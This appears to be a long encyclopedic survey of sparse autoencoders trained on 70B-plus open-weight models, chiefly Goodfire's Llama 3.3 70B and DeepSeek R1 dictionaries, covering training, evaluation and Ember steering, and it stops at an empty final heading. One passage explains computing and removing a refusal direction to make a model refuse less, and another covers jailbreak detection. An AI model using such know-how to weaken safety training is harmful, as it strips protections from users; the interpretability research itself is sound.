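# Sparse autoencoders trained on open-weight models of 70 billion parameters and more

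## What a sparse autoencoder is, and which models above 70 billion parameters have one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Many of these features match something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a style of writing. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use them to see what a language model represents and to change what it does.

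Training an SAE requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can only do it for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Most public SAEs are for models of about 30 billion parameters or fewer. Very few are for models of 70 billion or more, and the best known of these come from the company Goodfire. It released an SAE for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025 and two for DeepSeek R1 that April. Later it trained one for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The set of features an SAE has learned is its dictionary, and people also use that word for the trained SAE itself.

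### The residual stream

All of these models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* that the residual stream at any layer carries information from the input and all earlier layers. This makes it a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far. In Llama 3 70B, the model they studied, the vector is 8,192 numbers long.

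Individually, those numbers rarely mean much. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space instead of its own coordinate. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These directions can overlap a little if few concepts are present at once. For example, the directions for tax law and volcanoes can overlap because hardly any text needs both. An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions from the activations alone, though it may not recover everything. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier arguments that some of the structure in these models resists being split into a sparse sum of directions.

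### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ of length $d$ into a list $z$ of $n$ feature activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, used the plainest version on DeepSeek R1:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

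The max sets every negative entry to zero, so a feature is either off or active by some positive amount. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the two matrices and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

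The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes the use of features. The autoencoder learns its features without being given a list of concepts.

A toy case shows how the price works. Let the activations have only two numbers, and let the dictionary have four features whose directions are right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). Its width is the number of features, 4, and its expansion factor is the width divided by the length of the vector, 2. Suppose the encoder measures how far the activation points along each direction and then subtracts 0.5, which is the job of the bias. For a token with activation (3, −0.4), "right" scores 2.5 and everything else comes out negative, so only "right" is active and the reconstruction is (2.5, 0). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.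 With $\lambda$ = 1 the penalty is 2.5, for a loss of 2.91. A perfect reconstruction needs "right" at 3 and "down" at 0.4, and costs 3.4. So the sparser and slightly wrong answer wins. (The directions have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise training could escape the penalty by stretching the directions and shrinking the activations.)

A second token has activation (2, 4), so "right" and "up" are both active. The average number of active features over the two tokens, called the dictionary's L0, is 1.5. "Left" and "down" have not been active yet. If they stay off over millions of tokens, they are dead features, which take up space in the dictionary and represent nothing. Dead features do not recover by themselves, because the weights of a feature stuck at zero receive no training signal. Olson and colleagues dealt with this by resetting those weights.

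The penalty also shrinks activations. In the toy case, an activation that should have been 3 was reduced to 2.5. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the L0 directly. In Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, the configuration for the mathematics dictionary sets $k$ to 128.

The features in a newly trained dictionary are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common, which becomes the feature's automatic label. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for browsing features, shows the label "running large models" for feature 65,279 of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The site also lists the output words that the feature's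 direction favours most, and the top three are "models", "model" and the Chinese word for model. These words support "models" in the label, but not "running" or "large". Automatic labels in general are guesses from a sample of texts, often about right but sometimes more specific than the evidence allows.

### Steering

Since a feature is a direction, a person can add it to the residual stream as well as detect it there. The recipe is to pick a feature with direction $d$ and a strength $\alpha$, and then, while the model runs, to replace the activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

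$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The later layers compute from the altered vector as they would if the feature had been more active, or less active if $\alpha$ is negative. In the toy dictionary, adding 4 units of "right" to (0, 5) gives (4, 5). The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when the additions stop. Alibaba's Qwen Team gives an example in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its collection of SAEs for its own models. A Qwen3 model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were, found one for Chinese near the top and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared. This is a single showcase example, so it doesn't show how often steering works.

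A second way to intervene is to set the chosen feature to a fixed value and replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Unlike simple addition, this discards whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct. Demircan and colleagues used this method on Llama 3 70B. They had the model play a simple game for points and found a feature in block 34 that roughly tracked the temporal-difference error, a measure from reinforcement learning of how much better or worse things have turned out than expected (the correlation was 0.58). When they set the feature to zero, the model played significantly worse. When they instead zeroed the feature in that block least related to the error, the model's choices were no less like those of a reinforcement learner. Interventions like these test whether the model uses a feature, which a label based only on correlation cannot show.

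### The large models

Each SAE belongs to one layer of one model, so the model dimensions that matter most are the number of layers and the length of the activation vector. Llama 3.3 70B is a dense model, so every token passes through all of its parameters. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only part of the model. The active-parameter and layer counts for these two come from figures published by DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

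| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Layers | Length of activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 61 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 7,168 |

R1 has almost ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, but its activation vector is shorter, so an SAE with the same expansion factor is slightly smaller for R1 than for Llama. However, larger models need more compute for activation harvesting, which means running text through the model to record the activations on which the SAE trains.

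### The dictionaries

For Llama 3.3 70B, Goodfire gives the layer (50) and the L0 (121) on its model card but not the width, which can be worked out from the file size. The file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* takes up 4.3 gigabytes and stores each number in 4 bytes. The encoder and decoder each need 8,192 numbers per feature, or 65,536 bytes per feature together, so the file has room for about 65,600 features. The width is probably 65,536, which is a power of two and the width that *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports for Goodfire's dictionary for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. At that width, about one feature in 540 is active on an average token.

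Both R1 dictionaries sit at layer 37. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* describes one as trained on mathematics and the other on general reasoning. The mathematics one has an expansion factor of 4, which gives it 28,672 features. Much less is public about the Kimi K2 Thinking dictionary. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* says the company recorded activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens, but doesn't give the layer or the dictionary's width. In September 2026 the company's page on Hugging Face, the site where most of these files are kept, listed six models for download but none for Kimi, so outsiders can't check that dictionary or build on it.

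The known dictionaries for larger models have no more features than those for smaller ones, even though Goodfire argues in the same post that larger models encode more concepts and draw finer distinctions. Llama 3.3 70B got the same number of features as the 8B model, whose vectors are half as long, so the expansion factor is 8 for the 70B model and 16 for the 8B model. R1's mathematics dictionary has fewer than half as many features as Llama's, perhaps partly because it only has to cover one subject.

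Four other groups have trained SAEs on models of this size, mostly for narrower purposes:

- Demircan and colleagues trained separate SAEs for all 80 blocks of Llama 3 70B, in October 2024, before Goodfire released anything at this scale. They used activations from their own experiments, only 18,000 of them for the points game, and they warn that the SAEs are specific to those tasks.
- qresearch's *SAEs* includes one for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. Hugging Face shows a last update on 29 January 2025.
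- Olson and colleagues, at Intel Labs, trained one on layer 7 of R1 itself, using 200,000 activations recorded while the model worked through a simulated laboratory. They took the activations just before the router, the component that chooses experts for each token, because they wanted to know whether certain experts handle certain kinds of reasoning.
- Delisle and Tan trained theirs on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B, with 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, as one of ten models in a study of how researchers score SAEs.

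Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls the company's R1 dictionaries the first public ones for a "true reasoning model". Given these earlier and parallel efforts, that claim depends on the word "true", because qresearch's model also writes out its reasoning, which it learned to do from R1.

| Model | Trained by | Date | Layer | Width | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | January 2025 | 50 | 65,536 (from file size) | yes |
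| DeepSeek R1, mathematics | Goodfire | April 2025 | 37 | 28,672 | yes |
| DeepSeek R1, general reasoning | Goodfire | April 2025 | 37 | not found | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Goodfire | undated | undisclosed | undisclosed | none found |
| Llama 3 70B | Demircan and colleagues | October 2024 | all 80 | 8,192 or 16,384 | none found |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | qresearch | January 2025 | 48 | not found | yes |
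| DeepSeek R1, before the router | Olson and colleagues | 2025 | 7 | 28,672 | none found |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Delisle and Tan | November 2026 | 40 | 32,768 | link to the study's SAEs |

Goodfire and qresearch chose a layer about three-fifths of the way through the model. This choice fits a finding by Olson and colleagues, who compared how R1 and two smaller mixture-of-experts models routed the same word in different senses. The choice of experts depended most strongly on meaning in the intermediate layers. An SAE at that depth has a good chance of capturing concepts, but it will miss anything the model computes later.

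Other large open-weight models seem to have no SAEs. In November 2026 Neuronpedia listed several dozen releases, and the only SAE release among them for a model of 70 billion parameters or more was Goodfire's for Llama 3.3 70B. The list had no SAEs for gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 405B or any GLM model. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the R1 SAEs and qresearch's, but the models' developers have not released SAEs for them either. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* has SAEs for every layer of seven models, the largest of which are a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 35 billion. Alibaba has published far larger models.

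## Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire built its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary mainly to steer a chat model, which explains much of the design. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* introduced the dictionary in late 2024, when outsiders could use it only through the company's API. Goodfire released the file on 10 January 2025 with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neither post describes the training in much detail, but Goodfire calls its methods "broadly consistent" with those for its older Llama 3 8B dictionary. The best guide to how the 70B dictionary was built is therefore Goodfire's account of the older one, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024).

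### Recording the activations

Goodfire ran chat logs through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions, and recorded the residual stream at layer 50. The logs came from the public dataset described in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It contains a million conversations in 154 languages, collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to 25 language models. Most of the questions are about coding and software.

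Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Goodfire doesn't mention regenerating the answers with Llama. If it didn't regenerate them, the dictionary was trained largely on Llama's activations for text from weaker models rather than for its own replies.

Goodfire doesn't give the number of training tokens either, but it can be estimated from the dataset. An average conversation has 2.0 turns, with 69.5 tokens per prompt and 214.5 per response, which makes 568 million tokens in all. Zheng and colleagues counted these with Llama 2's tokenizer, which averages 3.17 characters of English per token, compared with 3.94 for Llama 3's, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With Llama 3's tokenizer, a single pass over the dataset therefore yields roughly 460 million activations, one per token.

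For the 8B model, Goodfire collected activations in a buffer, shuffled them when the buffer was full, wrote them to disk and loaded them from there for training. Neighbouring tokens in a conversation tend to have similar activations, so without shuffling, a training batch might come almost entirely from one discussion of Python, and training would keep adjusting the SAE to fit the most recent batch.

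### The training recipe

For the SAE itself, Goodfire started from a recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the April issue of a series of informal research notes by the AI company Anthropic. The encoder and decoder are the plain ones, with a bias added to the decoder. The main change is in the penalty:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2$$

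Anthropic's penalty multiplies each feature's activation $z_i$ by the length of its direction $W_{\text{dec},i}$. In the toy dictionary of the previous section, the penalty only worked if the directions kept a fixed length. If "right" has length 1 and activation 2.5, stretching it to length 10 and cutting the activation to 0.25 leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The old penalty would fall from 2.5 to 0.25, but Anthropic's stays at 2.5. The directions can therefore take any length during training, which Anthropic considered the most important improvement over its earlier method.

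The recipe also rescales the activations so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions, which is about 90.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 64 for the 8B model. This makes values of $\lambda$ comparable across models of different sizes. $\lambda$ rises from zero to its full value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training. With these settings, fewer than 1% of Anthropic's features were dead (inactive on 10 million samples) at the end of training, so the company stopped resetting the weights of dead features. A default run of 200,000 steps, at 2,048 or 4,096 activations a step, uses about 410 or 820 million activations. One pass over the chat logs would provide enough for the smaller run.

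Goodfire describes the recipe only as a starting point, so it is unclear how closely the 70B dictionary follows it. For the 8B model, the company tuned $\lambda$ and otherwise kept Anthropic's settings. It knew of newer designs, including TopK, but worried that they produced features active on a very large share of tokens, and it didn't want to delay its first release to investigate. A few months later, it used TopK for the R1 dictionaries.

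The finished dictionary has 65,536 features and an L0 of 121. Two matrices of 65,536 by 8,192 account for the file's 4.3 gigabytes. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which uses the dictionary to analyse text, reports the same number of features.

### Why layer 50

Goodfire reports that, in its experience, steering works best with narrow, sparse SAEs near the middle of the model. It says classification, which uses features to detect something in a text, probably benefits from wider SAEs placed early or late, depending on what one wants to detect. The company published no comparison of layers or widths to support this, but there are plausible reasons for it. At an early layer the model hasn't yet computed the more abstract concepts, and at a late one few layers remain for a change to take effect. A wide SAE may split "pirate" into separate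 features for pirate films, pirate speech and software piracy, which helps distinguish texts but makes it harder to steer the whole concept with one feature.

The layers Goodfire is known to have used for language models of this kind are all about three-fifths of the way through the model, at 62.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, 59% for Llama 3.1 8B (layer 19 of 32) and 61% for R1. Other researchers often use slightly deeper layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes using a layer about three-quarters of the way through as standard practice for single-layer SAEs.

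A dictionary trained on any single layer shows only which concepts are present at that layer. At layer 50, for example, it can't show which earlier layers produced a concept or what the 29 or so later layers do with it. It may also capture only part of a concept. When Goodfire steered the 8B model, some features worked reliably while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire guesses that the model builds some concepts over several layers. The SAE would then miss whatever later layers add, and steering would leave those additions unchanged.

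Training an SAE on every layer avoids some of this. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 70B, but with only 8,192 features per layer, as many as the model has dimensions. If models store more concepts than they have dimensions, dictionaries of that width can't have a feature for each concept. Goodfire instead suggests crosscoders, which learn a single set of features for many layers. It also suggests Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that one SAE can have both broad and specific features.

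### The feature map

Goodfire published an interactive map for browsing the dictionary, with a point for each feature. It made the map with UMAP, which projects high-dimensional points into two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. Nearby features are usually related, but the distance between far-apart clusters means little.

The clusters Goodfire picked out included cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, and several each for physics and programming. One large, detailed group dealt with sounds and individual characters. Another covered abstractions about names, such as placeholders, citations and prefixes. The company found this range surprising for an SAE trained only on internet chat. It also found many features that seemed to represent subtly different types of behaviour, but it had not verified that they had different effects when used for steering, so the differences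 may exist only in the labels.

Goodfire wondered whether the character features are affected by absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature already covers them. For example, a feature for words starting with S might not activate on "snake" because there is already a snake feature. Someone using the general feature as a detector would then miss such cases for no visible reason.

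Some features sit alone or in small groups far from the main mass. Many of these respond to formatting tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker, or to phrases that recur in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. Goodfire offers two explanations but tested neither. The first is that special tokens often have very large activations, so their features may also be large and therefore lie far from the others. This would fit with Anthropic's recipe, which lets directions grow to any length, but it only works if Goodfire drew the map without first rescaling the directions to equal length. The second is that these phrases occur so often that the model and the SAE have memorized them, and store them differently from concepts that come up in many contexts.

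### What training on chat data leaves out

Goodfire chose chat data deliberately. In its work on the 8B model, it also tried web text and found interesting features, but they transferred less well to chat. It suspects that many of the features that control a reply are active on the special tokens of the chat format, which web pages don't contain. Mixing chat with web text and other sources gave more varied features, but also more dead and rarely active ones, and the live ones seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire's explanation is that features become understandable before they become good for steering, and that a more varied dataset of the same size has fewer examples of each concept, so more features stop at the first stage.

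*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* measures the trade-off on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The researchers trained two SAEs on the model, closely following Anthropic's recipe. Each has 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One SAE learned from the same chat logs that Goodfire used and the other from the Pile, a large collection of web pages and other text. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The loss increase is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

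| SAE trained on | Tested on | Explained variance | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat | The Pile | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 80.8% | 0.280 |

On the Pile, the chat SAE damaged the model's predictions more than twice as much as the SAE trained on the Pile. But it represented refusal far better. The researchers computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to approximate that direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The experiment used one very small model, with one SAE per dataset, so the exact figures won't carry over to Llama 3.3 70B, though the overall pattern probably will.

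Goodfire's dictionary is therefore likely to be weaker on text that people rarely pasted into a chatbot in 2023, such as legal judgments or whole books. It is probably also weaker on long contexts, since the average conversation had fewer than 600 tokens. Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used the dictionary to search collections of text. It did worse on biology abstracts and short stories than on chat responses, R1's reasoning and the Pile. The good result on the Pile suggests that chat logs contain a wider range of text than one might expect.

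### Removed features and missing labels

The same chat logs contain a lot of unpleasant material. An automatic filter flagged 54,427 of the million conversations, mostly for sexual content, and Zheng and colleagues warn that it missed many others. An SAE trained on the logs learns features for this material. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from the 70B dictionary and about 30% from the one for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath says the company targeted features for dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour.

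The two percentages include dead features as well as harmful ones, and Goodfire doesn't give separate figures. For the 70B model, 3.5% is about 2,300 features. If the 8B dictionary has the same width, 30% of it is nearly 20,000. Most of the difference is probably dead features, since both dictionaries were trained on the same conversations and it is hard to see why the smaller model would have over eight times as many harmful features.

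Goodfire reasoned that the potential harm was limited. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. The company doubted that publishing SAEs for the leading open models of the time would affect more serious risks, such as biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models didn't seem capable enough. It promised to develop safety evaluations as it moved to larger models and offered the unmoderated SAEs to safety researchers on request.

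This is a reasonable argument for releasing the dictionary, but a weaker one for removing the features. The chat logs and the training recipe are public, so anyone who can afford to run the model can train an unmoderated version. Misuse doesn't require an SAE either. Subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones gives a refusal direction, and removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less. Removing the features also makes the dictionary harder for honest users to interpret. If a researcher searches the public file for a harmful concept and finds nothing, Llama may not represent the concept, the SAE may have missed it, or Goodfire may have removed it.

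The file is still the right size for 65,536 features, so Goodfire probably blanked the removed ones. Feature 44,875 may be one of them, since Neuronpedia has no label for it and no record of it activating on 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each. It could also be dead, or too rare to appear in those 1.3 million tokens. By contrast, the "running large models" feature from the previous section is active on 0.169% of tokens according to Neuronpedia, close to the dictionary's average of 0.185%.

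Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, leaving 4,015 without one. They suggest that Goodfire's removals may explain the gap, but Goodfire removed only 3.5% of the features, or about 2,300. The other 1,700 or so may have been active too rarely for anyone to label, but nobody has published an explanation.

The file never included Goodfire's own labels. Users got them through the company's API, which was deprecated by February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced a replacement in late 2025, with new automatic labels and a page for each feature.

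Even the 61,521 labelled features do not each represent a separate concept. In the 8B model, Goodfire often found "echo" features, which respond to much the same text as each other. The sparsity penalty permits this because it is the same for two features at half strength as for one at full strength. Echoes made it harder to suppress a behaviour, because the others often stayed active when one was turned down.

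### Quality measures that Goodfire did not publish

Goodfire says it evaluated the dictionary on "typical sparsity and fidelity metrics" but reports only the sparsity, an L0 of 121. It is hard to judge the dictionary's quality from L0 alone. Anthropic found that training for twice as long with half the features could lower the L0 by 30% while changing the reconstruction error by less than 1%.

The missing figures are the ones that most researchers report first: the reconstruction error or explained variance, and the effect on the model's predictions. For the second, Goodfire defined a measure called fidelity:

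$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{l_{\text{SAE}} - l}{l_{\text{ablated}} - l}$$

Here $l$ is the model's normal loss, $l_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the real activation, and $l_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss with zeros in its place. A value of 0 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 1 means it raises the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros. Researchers usually subtract this value from 1 and call the difference the share of the loss recovered.

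The share of loss recovered can make an SAE look more faithful than it is. The chat SAE for the small Qwen model recovered 96% of the loss on chat data, but deleting the activation raises the loss by about 10, so the missing 4% is an increase of 0.39. That increase means the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability on average. A fidelity score for the Llama dictionary would therefore have needed the raw losses beside it.

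Goodfire also tested steering by having the model act out traits such as melancholy or talking like a pirate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the replies from 0 to 10. Apart from one demonstration with a pirate feature, Goodfire hasn't published those results either, nor any scores for the accuracy of the 70B labels. Outsiders can measure the reconstruction because the model and the file are public, but only for the dictionary as it was after the removals.

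Researchers can't measure from one file how many of the SAE's features would reappear if Goodfire trained it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) retrained an SAE for Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and just 30% of its 131,000 features reappeared. They also found that SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty, which Goodfire used here, were more stable than TopK SAEs.

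The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and compared each with the one trained on the most. The SAEs trained on less data came close in reconstruction. But in one set of SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features closely matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. So a good reconstruction score for Goodfire's dictionary wouldn't show that another training run would produce the same features.

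## Steering Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's Ember interface

In September 2024, Goodfire launched a public chat website where visitors could adjust the SAE features of Llama 3 8B and see how the replies changed. In December it launched Ember, an API for steering Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B with SAE features, along with a browser playground. Several outside studies of the 70B model's SAE later used Ember.

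### The chat preview

The preview combined an ordinary chat window with the SAE at layer 19. When a visitor changed a feature, Goodfire encoded the activation, replaced that feature's value, decoded the result and added back the error, meaning whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If $z_i$ is the feature's old value, $\tilde{z}_i$ the new one and $d_i$ its direction, the new activation works out as

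$$\tilde{x} = x + (\tilde{z}_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

In the toy dictionary from the first section, the feature "right" was active at 2.5 for the activation (3, −0.4), so the reconstruction was (2.5, 0) and the error was (0.5, −0.4). Raising "right" to 4 gives (4, 0), and adding the error back gives (4.5, −0.4). This preserves the −0.4 even though no active feature represents it. Demircan and colleagues' method would have lost the −0.4 because it keeps only the reconstruction.

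Goodfire also estimated each feature's effect on the model's reply to show visitors which features were worth changing. For each token in the reply, it took the model's score for that token, subtracted the average score of all possible tokens, and calculated how much a small increase in each feature would raise the difference. Subtracting the average excludes features that raise every token's score equally. Goodfire then added up each feature's effects over all positions in the text and displayed the features with the largest totals. This method doesn't rely on feature labels, so it works even when a label is wrong.

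Visitors could set a feature anywhere between the highest activation Goodfire had recorded for it and the negative of that value. Negative values help block a feature. One feature was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing one often took several, partly because of echo features. Goodfire also suspects that later layers sometimes restore a single suppressed feature.

### Ember's operations

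Ember let programmers make these edits from their own code. A user started with a "variant", a list of edits that Ember applied while the model ran. Users could save a variant as a small text file and load it later.

The simplest way to find a feature was to search for it. Ember compared the user's phrase with the feature labels by meaning and returned the ten closest matches by default, according to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, so the results depended on the quality of the labels. On the 8B model, Goodfire had trouble labelling many of the most influential features, because these are often active on punctuation or special tokens. Claude, which wrote the labels, tended to describe the token instead of the information about the context that the model had stored there. A search for "formal writing style" could therefore miss a feature that makes the model write formally.

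After choosing a feature, users set its value, typically between −1 and 1 in Goodfire's documentation. The documentation doesn't define the unit, but 1 probably meant the feature's highest recorded activation, as it did in the preview.

In contrast search, the user supplied two sets of example conversations, and Ember returned the features that best distinguished them, five for each set by default. In Goodfire's example, each set has one conversation that starts with "Hi how are you?" One reply begins "I'm doing well" and the other "Arr my spirits be high". The example code calls the results formal and informal features, but a feature for pirates would separate these two replies just as well, so users needed enough varied examples to rule out such alternatives. Even then, the features that best separate two sets may not be the best ones to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor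 Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this on several tasks and steering methods, and found that simply taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice.

AutoSteer needed only a description, such as "be funny". Sprejer (2025), in *Mind the Coherence Gap*, summarizes its steps from Goodfire's documentation:

1. Generate examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't.
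2. Find the features that distinguish them.
3. Optimize a value for each of those features.
4. Return the features and values as a list of edits.

AutoSteer thus automated a contrast search and also chose the strengths.

Users could also make an edit conditional. Goodfire's example turned on pirate speech whenever a feature for whales rose above 0.3. Another command stopped the reply when a chosen feature became too active. Goodfire was most excited about using conditions against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. A variant could detect a jailbreak and turn up the model's refusal feature. The company reported greater resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of performance. A conditional edit should do less damage than one that is always on, because it doesn't affect other conversations unless the detector misfires.

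### The pirate demonstration

Goodfire used a single feature for talking like a pirate to show the damage a constant edit can do. It asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering the feature at a range of strengths. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate, in a unit Goodfire called the centiClaude.

At a strength of 0.4, a few bits of pirate speech appeared. At about 0.5, the style changed completely and the score rose sharply. At 0.6, most of the facts were still correct, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1.0, many were wrong, and the model had begun to use nautical units such as knots and to give much more ordinary magnitudes. At 1.4, every factual claim was false.

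The score stayed high even at a steering strength of 1.4. Claude was told to score coherence and pirate style, and an answer can have both without containing any true statements. Someone who tuned the strength by this score alone would have had no reason to prefer 0.6 to 1.4. Goodfire suggests having the judge model check facts too, or scoring them separately, but warns that automatic scoring may have other unnoticed flaws.

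Goodfire doesn't know how steering damages the model's recall of facts. Part of the explanation may be that Llama rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each later layer reads it. If the vector has length 10 and steering adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to it, rescaling shrinks the original vector to 71% of its former size. Adding 20 shrinks it to 45%. This could weaken recall in general, but it doesn't explain the knots, which look more like the pirate concept spreading from the style of the answer into its content.

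The demonstration covers one feature and one question, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to other cases. But steering within a fairly narrow range of strengths produced the full pirate style and kept most of the facts intact.

### AutoSteer compared with a plain instruction

The simplest alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. They used 14 target behaviours, including being funny, concise, empathetic and misleading. The models had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, and GPT-4o-mini rated that reasoning for coherence and for the target behaviour, with a top score of 5.

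| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| | Instruction | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | AutoSteer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| | Instruction | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| | AutoSteer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |

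Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance. On the 70B model, however, the instruction barely changed the behaviour, raising the score by only 0.02. It did no harm, but the request to work through an exam question may have overridden it. AutoSteer did change the behaviour, but accuracy was 13.5 percentage points lower than with the instruction. The loss varied widely between behaviours. Steering the 70B model to be motivational cut its accuracy to 36.3%.

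Some of these errors were replies, usually incoherent, that never gave an answer in the required format, which the researchers counted as wrong. The study tested AutoSteer only at its default strength. In the pirate demonstration, answers ranged from mostly true to entirely false depending on the strength, so a lower setting might have kept much of the behaviour with fewer errors.

Prompting did better in Sprejer's earlier, smaller test, which used open-ended requests such as writing a story about a cat. It matched or beat AutoSteer on most behaviours without making the text less coherent. Sprejer also tried a simpler way of choosing features. Ember found the ten features whose labels were closest to the request, and Llama 3.3 70B chose three of them and set their strengths. On the 70B model, this method generally beat AutoSteer on behaviour and coherence. Goodfire updated its software after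 Sprejer ran the test in January 2025, so later versions of AutoSteer may have been better.

Goodfire presented steering partly as an addition to prompting. *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argues that editing a model's internals can be much more powerful than relying on "black box methods alone", meaning prompting and fine-tuning. The combined condition in the table tests something close to this claim. It produced the strongest behaviour on the 8B model, but on the 70B model it was weaker than AutoSteer alone.

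### AxBench and the replies to it

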